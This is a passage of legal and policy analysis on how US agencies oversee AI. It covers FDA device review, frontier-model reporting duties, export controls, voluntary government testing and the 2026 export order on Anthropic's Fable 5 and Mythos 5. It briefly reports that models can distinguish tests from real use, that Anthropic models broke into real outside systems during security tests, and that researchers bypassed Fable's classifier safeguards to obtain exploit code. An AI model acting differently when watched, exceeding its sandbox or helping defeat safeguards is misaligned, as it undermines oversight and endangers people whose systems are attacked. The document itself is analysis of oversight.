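The comparison with doctors is limited because a company can replace the model inside a product overnight, whereas a doctor who passes an exam remains the same person. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) raises a more basic problem. A maker normally sets pass marks from its own specification of what the device should do, and the paper does not explain how to write one for a product with such varied outputs.

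### Testing before sale or monitoring afterwards

The paper also discusses whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. A company might repeat the original tests at intervals, have independent clinicians check a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* supports the trade, arguing that monitoring catches failures no one could predict and that moving more of the work to after sale would save companies time and money while giving the FDA more evidence. Innolitics is a consultancy for device makers, so it has an interest in the outcome. But its point about unpredictable failures is sound, because any set of tests covers only a small part of what patients will say to a chatbot.

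Monitoring protects patients only if it finds the failures. NHTSA learned of the Santa Monica crash on the day it happened because a car hitting a child is obvious, but a mistake in an X-ray report may go unnoticed for months, and no one may ever trace it to the software. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture a gradual decline in accuracy, because a decline is not a reportable event.

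The FDA would therefore have to get the data from companies. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that makers should ensure their products keep working but that in her experience this does not always happen. The pilot that ended in 2022 had already shown that the FDA could not demand information beyond what the statute required. Lenz thinks the proposed monitoring may need new legal powers. Lenz adds that the FDA has previously said it would accept evidence gathered after sale but has been reluctant to do so.

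*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA web page introducing the paper, leaves open whether existing law allows any of these approaches. Patients, clinicians and companies sent hundreds of submissions before the comment period closed on 19 October 2026, according to Reuter, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the agency aims to issue formal guidance.

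Demanding more evidence before sale also gives companies more reason to avoid review altogether, and patients may end up relying on products that the FDA never examines. Whether software is a device depends largely on what its maker intends it for, so a general chatbot that people happen to ask about their symptoms falls outside the FDA's authority. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools now on sale in health care are limited to uses that don't make them devices, such as administrative work.

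## Frontier AI from 2023 to 2026: reporting duties, export rules and voluntary testing

General chatbots fall outside the FDA's authority, and Congress has not put them under any other agency. The most capable chatbots run on frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the best available. Since 2023, two presidents have used laws on defence production, exports and government purchasing to try to learn what these models can do, and sometimes to restrict them.

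### What officials do not know about a new model

Developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit security flaws in software, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a company network with some reliability, as Ball and Frazier report in *Kicking the Tires* (2026). The attack would take a person about 20 hours. OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities.

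Tests can also miss dangerous behaviour. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that some models can distinguish tests from real use, so a good result before release may be weak evidence that a model is safe. The report calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Officials who act on thin evidence may impose measures that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but officials have less time to decide because a developer may release a stronger model within months.

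### Existing laws that might apply

In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (2024), the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, considered whether officials could use existing law to track and license AI chips, the training of frontier models and their release. It concluded that they could not, though some laws could support parts of such a system.

| Law | What Congress wrote it for | What it might allow | Weakest link |
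| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Supplying the military in the Korean War | Demanding information from developers, or steering chips towards approved ones | It is mainly about getting things made |
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Keeping sensitive goods and know-how from foreign rivals | Requiring a licence before foreigners get a model | It generally does not reach published models |
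| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Sanctions in a foreign emergency | Making foreign sales depend on safety tests | It exempts "information" |
| Federal Trade Commission Act (1914) | Fair competition and, later, consumer protection | Suing developers over careless releases | Weapons and national security are far from its usual work |
| Communications Act (1934), section 606(c) | Control of radio in wartime | Closing or seizing computers in an emergency | No president has used it this way |

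Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Commerce Department has mostly used it for one-off surveys of particular industries, and its last survey of AI before 2024 was in 1994. LawAI found the public arguments against using it on AI developers legally dubious, though it considered an open-ended reporting duty in peacetime unusual. Ball and Frazier are more sceptical, arguing that the power exists to find weak points in the country's supply chains and that forcing a company to hand over a model does not fit that purpose. A demand for test results seems much easier to defend than an order to submit a model for approval, because only the first is plainly a request for information. The Act needs periodic renewal, and the 2019 renewal ran to September 2025, but Ball and Frazier still discussed the Act as a usable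 power in May 2026.

Export law has proved the most useful of the five. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that need a licence for some or all destinations. An "export" can include showing controlled software to a foreign national inside the United States. BIS can also require a licence for a given export by sending the company an "is informed" letter. In August 2022 it used one to restrict Nvidia's sales of certain chips to China and Russia immediately. When Nvidia redesigned its chips to fall just under a later limit, BIS extended the limit to the new designs in October 2023. That took a year, much less time than the revisions that Blais and Wagner studied.

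Congress exempted most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) need not ask for comments first, and courts do not ordinarily apply arbitrary-and-capricious review. A company can still argue that BIS went beyond its statute or violated the Constitution. In the 1990s courts struck down export rules that stopped people publishing encryption software, because computer code can be protected speech. LawAI thinks a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, may get less protection because people cannot read them. No court had settled this when LawAI wrote.

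The emergency powers law applies only when a threat comes at least substantially from abroad, and it covers only dealings with a foreign country or national. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed using it to require cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers and report any who might be training a dangerous model. The law became a riskier basis for new programmes in February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that it does not authorise tariffs.

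The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". It has used this power to build something like a code of data security, mostly through settlements requiring outside audits, and it has made some companies delete models built on illegally collected data. It could try to use this power against careless AI releases too. It can also demand information for industry studies, as it did in September 2025 from seven companies that offer companion chatbots. But LawAI found little sign that the FTC wanted to police frontier safety in general.

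Section 606(c) of the Communications Act covers devices that emit radio waves and could serve as navigation aids from more than five miles away. This wording might unintentionally include most computers in a data centre. Ball and Frazier dismiss this idea in one sentence.

### The 2023 reporting duty

President Biden first relied on the Defense Production Act. Under that law, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require companies to report on the most powerful models they were training or planned to train. Companies had to describe how they protected the training process and the model weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until Commerce set its own definition, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data.

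A company can estimate whether it will cross such a threshold before training starts, and nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous. Like the plant-pest trigger for engineered crops, the threshold selects products for examination by how they were made. It has a similar weakness, since a developer that learns to train more efficiently can build an equally capable model below the threshold. As a trigger for a report, though, it placed little burden on companies when it covered a harmless model.

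Commerce was demanding reports by late January 2024 but published no details. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, and it never finalized that rule. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, before any court had ruled on whether the Defense Production Act allowed it. The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months. Because the reports were confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether officials learned anything from them.

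### The January 2025 rule on model weights

In its last days the Biden administration used export law to control the models themselves. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it without the company that trained it. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes an interim final rule, later known as the AI Diffusion Rule, that required a licence to send the unpublished weights of certain models anywhere in the world. The rule again used the threshold of 10^26 operations. BIS would normally refuse a licence if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 17 other listed places, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan.

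Under the rule, a closed model needed no licence if it was less powerful than the best open-weight model, whose weights anyone could download. As open models improved, the threshold for needing a licence would rise without a new rulemaking. But because open models were exempt, a developer that needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could publish them to everyone without one. BIS had little choice about this, given the limits of export law and the free-speech problem.

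Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025. That month BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, which it never enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS formally repealed the rule only in November 2026, removing the control on model weights as well as the worldwide chip licences. The rule therefore stayed on the books for nearly two years with no effect. The case shows that an agency can abandon a rule it wrote without waiting for Congress by announcing that it will rescind the rule and not enforcing it.

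### Testing by agreement

The Trump administration kept one part of the earlier approach, testing models with the developers' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs the tests. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give it access to new models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did the same in May 2026. According to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can see what a model could do if misused. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

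Mythos led the White House to go further. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* cites reports that an early draft of the order would have made review mandatory. A later draft gave the government up to 90 days of access. Trump called off the signing in May, saying he feared the order would weaken American companies against China. On 2 June he signed a version that shortened the period to 30 days.

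Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives agencies 60 days to set up a review of AI models. They must build a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure, and help choose those partners. This puts the review earlier than much of the press reported, which described it as 30 days before public release.

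The order does not cite a particular statute for the review and does not need one, because developers can refuse. It expressly rules out using the section to create mandatory licensing or pre-approval. Its trigger is better targeted than the 2023 one because it depends on a model's capabilities rather than the computing used to train it. However, it covers only cyber capabilities, and a company cannot tell on its own whether its model is covered when the threshold is secret.

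The agencies met the deadline. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was complete but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026), and the White House planned to discuss it with companies the next day. The White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

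### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The president has told federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to:

- monitoring of models in training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and controls to stop models from hacking into systems
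- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

The concern about hacking was practical because, in the previous two months, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests after being told they were in a simulation.

Trump called the arrangement "self-policing". It names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and leaves the companies to meet regularly and agree on standards. Rivals who agree on how to develop their products may be breaking antitrust law, and private plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust suits over voluntary agreements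 that the president has approved for national defence. This is probably the Act's least contested use for AI, though the section gives the government no power over a company that stays out.

Under the accord, legislation may come later if it makes sense "over time". A new federal task force, whose leaders include the FTC's chairman, was to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of early October. Several states have passed laws that require safety plans and incident reports, and Illinois has required audits. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same ideas.

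### Renting chips from abroad

The administration has been more willing to issue binding rules about chips. Under existing rules, companies based in China could not buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere, such as in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will supply a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already supply such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

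The threshold is 12 million units on BIS's scale of processing power, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips. That is less than half the amount the abandoned Diffusion Rule let a company ship to one customer in a year without a licence. BIS also gave itself a new power to send companies "is informed" letters under the rule.

The main legal weakness of the restriction on remote access to AI chips is that BIS had previously advised that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power to regulate this access, and that Congress has not passed it. Since *Loper Bright*, judges are unlikely to give much weight to the view of an agency that recently held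 the opposite one. The majority in *West Virginia* also counted Congress's rejection of a similar scheme against EPA.

BIS can reasonably argue that it is using an existing power to close a new loophole. It has long controlled how buyers use American chips after export, and the new rule treats a data centre's switch to a forbidden use as a transfer that needs a licence. This argument works better for new shipments than for the requirement that existing data centres get a licence to keep serving their customers. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the underlying prohibition for that requirement. An agency also usually wants to show a court that it used its own expertise. That may be harder here because, by BIS's own account in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule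 and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government also has power over AI companies as a customer. LawAI noted that a president can probably attach safety conditions to AI contracts, because courts require only a "reasonably close nexus" between such conditions and economical and efficient purchasing. The conditions would bind only companies that want federal business, though the government could extend their reach by forbidding contractors to deal with companies that do not comply.

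The government's most serious use of its purchasing power so far came in a contract dispute with Anthropic, which wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk shortly before Mythos Preview appeared. According to Tom's Hardware, the designation bars defence contractors from using the company's technology. Congress wrote the supply-chain laws mainly to keep out products that a hostile power could sabotage, but officials applied them here to an American company.

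The courts have split. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

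The majority's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the rest of federal policy. Under the September accord, companies are supposed to monitor their models in use and fix what goes wrong, which requires that same ability to influence them. The dispute also affects the voluntary reviews, because a company that has seen the government punish a rival may feel unable to refuse a request or may hesitate to hand over its most sensitive models. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners against companies that fall out with the administration.

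### Whether voluntary testing is enough

Ball and Frazier make a good case for starting with voluntary tests. The president probably cannot require such tests, and the leading companies already take part. No developer wants to explain after a wave of cyberattacks why it skipped a federal test. They suggest a window of two or three weeks, after which the federal cybersecurity agency could use an existing emergency fund to help hospitals, towns and companies prepare. Voluntary testing also suits thin evidence better than a rule would, because nobody yet knows which tests predict harm. CAISI can drop a bad test quickly, while an agency that had written it into a rule might still be enforcing it ten years later.

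The agreements also give CAISI a version of the product with its safeguards removed, which few agencies could demand. NHTSA's crash order produces reports only after a crash, but those reports are compulsory. Companies that volunteer for testing decide what to hand over and in what form, as participants did in the FDA's precertification pilot.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that, under Order 14409, a major developer might decline to take part, the secret criteria might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the new clearinghouse meant to coordinate software repairs. NIST, whose testing centre has done the 40 evaluations, is only consulted on the benchmark, and the NSA makes the decision.

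Secrecy is a more basic weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It also objects that no published criteria determine who counts as a trusted partner. It proposes that NIST publish the criteria and that federally funded research centres, which already hold security clearances and take no money from developers, check the assessments. Some secrecy is necessary, since a published benchmark of cyberattacks would help attackers and let developers train for the test, but that does not justify hiding the procedure. Publication matters more here than in an ordinary rulemaking, because a voluntary framework has no comments or lawsuits to expose an agency's errors.

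The administration can fix all of those faults itself, but not the lack of authority. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI has called for Congress to make pre-release testing by CAISI mandatory for the most powerful models. It also points out that such tests would favour large, well-funded companies over cheaper rivals. OpenAI's commercial interest doesn't make its proposal wrong. Under Order 14409, officials can only ask a developer not to release a model that a test has found dangerous. When the government wanted a developer to suspend access to its models in June 2026, it used export law.

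## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which expressly ruled out mandatory licensing of new AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use its two newest models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The restriction lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on it.

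### From release to reversal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Before the release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours trying to defeat these safeguards. None found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

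By 12 June officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

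The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. An unnamed official told Axios much the same, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic did not mention such a request in its statement that day. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

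Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic, "until further notice", to obtain a licence before sending either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal penalties.

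Two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" now allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports. He attached a list of approved organisations and lifted the requirement for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June Commerce removed the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed access for others.

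In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised that when a new model advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, and lend them staff. It also promised to report serious bypasses quickly, set aside computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

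### The provisions Lutnick cited

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, as it had with Nvidia in 2022. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China. They usually concern particular customers who may be involved in weapons programmes, and a public restriction often follows. The Anthropic letter instead covered nearly all non-Americans.

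According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay, Lutnick cited two legal provisions, and neither fits easily.

The first, a regulation on military intelligence, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will be used for military intelligence in China, Russia, Venezuela or one of several other named countries, or by those countries' military-intelligence services anywhere. BIS defines such a use narrowly. The item must help develop, produce, operate or maintain certain military goods, in support of an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces. Licence applications start with a presumption of refusal.

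Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence use he feared, or why the order had to cover a lawyer in Canada as well as an intelligence officer in Moscow. The best explanation for the order's breadth is that the regulation also covers the risk of "diversion". A ban limited to Russia would have been easy to evade, because a Russian officer could open an account from Germany and Anthropic could not check who its users were. The government would still have had to connect Fable to the kind of military goods the definition requires.

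The other provision, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, requires the Secretary of Commerce to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It allows "interim controls", including a notice to one person that a licence is required. But that power covers only technology that the government has already identified through an interagency process, which under the U.S. Code must "include a notice and comment period". When deciding how strict to be, the Secretary must also consider the technology's likely uses and users and which countries already face export restrictions.

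On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) lists a dozen questions, including what evidence Commerce had, whether other models could do the same things, and what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted. The members asked for answers by 26 June.

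The text makes it hard to read "interim" as permission to act before the process is complete, because interim controls apply to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", the subsection that requires public comment. An official could still argue for that reading, since an emergency power that required comment first would be of little use.

### Does answering a prompt release a technology?

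Even if Commerce could control the models, it had to show that letting someone use them was an export. Exporting usually means sending an item abroad, but the regulations also cover "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. This counts as an export to that person's home country, so a chip engineer who explains a controlled process to a Chinese colleague in California may need a licence. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

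The outcome then depends on what counts as a "release". The Bureau of Industry and Security says a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in an "oral or written" exchange.

Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the model weights probably receive controlled technology, if the weights are controlled at all. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export law. But an ordinary user never sees them, because the model runs on a server and sends back only its answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay concludes that calling this a release of the model is "a considerable stretch", and cites BIS's past positions. In 2016 the bureau explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. It also excludes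 object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, although a skilled person can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

That last exclusion weakens what would probably be the government's best reply. Rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that the Chinese lab DeepSeek does this. Commerce could therefore argue that access to a model gives away the technology, only more slowly. But if sharing object code is not a release even though someone could laboriously copy the technology from it, it is hard to see why giving access to a chatbot should be one.

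Rozenshtein offers the government a better theory. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Fable's answer to a foreign user explains how to build a controlled hacking tool, the answer itself may be controlled technology, and Anthropic has plainly released it in writing. This theory does not depend on the model weights leaving the server, but it covers only the dangerous answers. Lutnick's letter controlled the models as a whole, so the government would have to argue that a total ban was a necessary precaution because Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop those answers. That argument depends on the disputed facts about the bypass.

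Anthropic could also have invoked an exception for published software, which the *Harvard Law Review* essay considers plausible. This argument seems weaker than the one about release because users received answers from the model but never a copy of it, which is also why the release argument is strong.

### What the government knew

The government never published its evidence. Lutnick gave Anthropic no specific reasons, and the public learned the letter's wording only because Bloomberg obtained it. Most of what is known about the bypass comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in minimising it.

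Anthropic says that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also gave the single exploit demonstration to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could reproduce it. If Anthropic is right, the order kept nothing from adversaries, who could use a Chinese model for the same work. Others could repeat the test, which makes it better evidence than an assertion. But Anthropic chose the test, and its description of the bypass expanded. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on 12 June, mentioned only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Its account of 30 June added the exploit code.

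Sacks, defending the administration he had worked for, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" but offered no technical details. A cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings disagreed, saying the Amazon team had asked only what "normal defenders would ask AI", according to *The Fable Fiasco*, published by R Street, a free-market think tank that opposed the order.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the decision before a House committee. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that this work belongs to CAISI, the testing body in another part of the department. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is right, the only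 evaluator Kessler named did not share the concern behind the order, though CAISI may have reached that view only after the letter went out.

Officials also reportedly feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that this report rests on a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with the company. If true, it would explain the references to military intelligence much better than the Amazon report does.

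Hoefer, a government-relations strategist in Washington, describes two standards the government could have applied. It could ask whether a model materially adds to what an adversary can already do, a question Anthropic answers by comparing its models with others. Or it could control any model that has a sensitive capability, whatever else is available. Hoefer thinks the second approach has more merit than its critics admit, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. It is also easier to administer, since officials don't have to track every rival model. But it could cover almost every frontier model, and Commerce did not restrict the others.

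### If the order had been an ordinary rule

An ordinary rule would have gone through several checks that the letter avoided.

| Safeguard | Ordinary rule | The June letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice and public comment | Required, unless the agency shows good cause | None |
| Published reasons | Required | None |
| Review by other agencies | The White House reviews important rules | BIS did not seek it |
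| Court review of the agency's reasoning | Arbitrary-and-capricious test | Excluded by statute |
| Court review of the agency's legal power | Judges decide what the statute means | Possible only through narrow claims |

The letter as written would almost certainly have failed the *State Farm* test, which requires an agency to connect its decision to the evidence. Lutnick offered no evidence, and his lawyers could not have supplied reasons afterwards. A judge would also have expected Commerce to explain why it restricted only one company if rival models could do the same work.

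Commerce could probably have justified the order better. It might have claimed good cause for skipping public comment, since advance notice would have given attackers a reason to act quickly. It could then have explained that Fable and Mythos are the same model, that Mythos finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people, and that a small hole in the safeguards might lead to a bigger one. The first two points come from Anthropic's own description of its products. The third is a prediction, and courts are deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Commerce would not have needed proof that anyone had used the bypass to do harm.

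A better explanation would not have resolved the doubt about Commerce's legal power. Since *Loper Bright*, a court would decide for itself what "release" means, and BIS's earlier statements weigh against the order's reading. Commerce had never claimed this power before, and in January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to grant it. The Supreme Court treated similar facts as reasons to doubt EPA's authority when it rejected the Clean Power Plan.

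### What courts can still review

With narrow exceptions, section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts government actions under the 2018 export law from the Administrative Procedure Act's notice-and-comment rules. It also exempts them from sections 701 to 706 of that act, which contain the right to sue an agency and the arbitrary-and-capricious test.

A National Academies report on export controls describes a similar exemption from judicial review in the export law of 1979. Such an exemption makes some sense for a secret shipment of military electronics, where a public hearing could reveal what the government knows, but less sense for a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

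Courts can still hear claims that an order violates the Constitution or that an official acted wholly outside the statute. But in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited the second kind of claim to cases where an agency exceeds its powers and breaks a specific prohibition, so an agency that merely misreads its statute can win.

The 2018 Act bars the Secretary from using the emerging-technology power to control anything "described in section 1702(b)", the part of the emergency powers law that protects information and informational materials. The *Harvard Law Review* essay treats this protection as a limit on sanctions but not on export regulations, yet the provision Lutnick cited includes it by reference. A challenger could therefore have argued that an AI model's answers are informational materials. Commerce could have replied that it also relied on the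 military-intelligence regulation, which rests on other powers. The exemption also leaves in place the requirement for public comment before identifying an emerging technology, because it is in the export law itself, though ignoring that requirement is different from violating a prohibition.

### The Legion lawsuit

Only a customer, Legion LegalTech, tested any of these arguments in court. The company, based in San Jose, California, makes software for lawyers and had built its product around Fable. Its development team included Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June the company sued in federal court in Washington, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports.

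Legion argued that the order exceeded the export law and the emergency powers law and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also raised the argument about informational materials, and asked the court to set the order aside and grant an injunction in the meantime. The claim under the Administrative Procedure Act looked the weakest because of the exemption for what Commerce does under the export law. Legion could have answered that the exemption doesn't cover an order outside that law.

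Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped its claims before the court ruled on them (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026).

Anthropic, which was already suing the government over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, did not challenge the export order. It had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier, according to Fortune (2026), which gave it a strong reason to settle. HSF Kramer, which advises businesses, suggests that other companies in its position may also do better by negotiating than by suing. If they follow that advice, courts will rarely rule on these letters. A developer that loses its main product can't easily wait for a judgment, and Commerce can end a case by withdrawing the order.

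### The case for the order

Agencies in the earlier cases took years to act on new evidence, but Commerce acted three days after the release, when a huge number of people already had access to the product. If the bypass had been the first sign of a universal jailbreak, waiting a few weeks could have given attackers one of the most powerful hacking tools available. Officials could not rule that out on 12 June, and Anthropic itself expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

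The order was also easy to undo. Commerce narrowed it after two weeks and lifted it four days later. By then Anthropic had a better classifier and had promised the government more access. Hardly any other agency decision in these cases changed so quickly as officials learned more. This is close to Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to correct.

*The Anthropic episode*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, suggests that officials may have had a genuine safety concern but used the wrong instrument. On this reading, the order targeted foreigners because export law was the only tool immediately available, which would also explain why the order fits its legal basis so badly.

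The shutdown did harm security in some ways. The UK AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them. Companies lost a tool for finding their own security flaws, and the order covered foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped fix the problem.

### The case against it

The critics' most persuasive complaint is that nobody outside the government knows what standard Fable failed or what it had to do to pass, so other developers cannot tell whether their models would face the same treatment. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected at the July hearing that major policy is now made in private letters to individual companies. Kessler confirmed that these letters, unlike licence applications, do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

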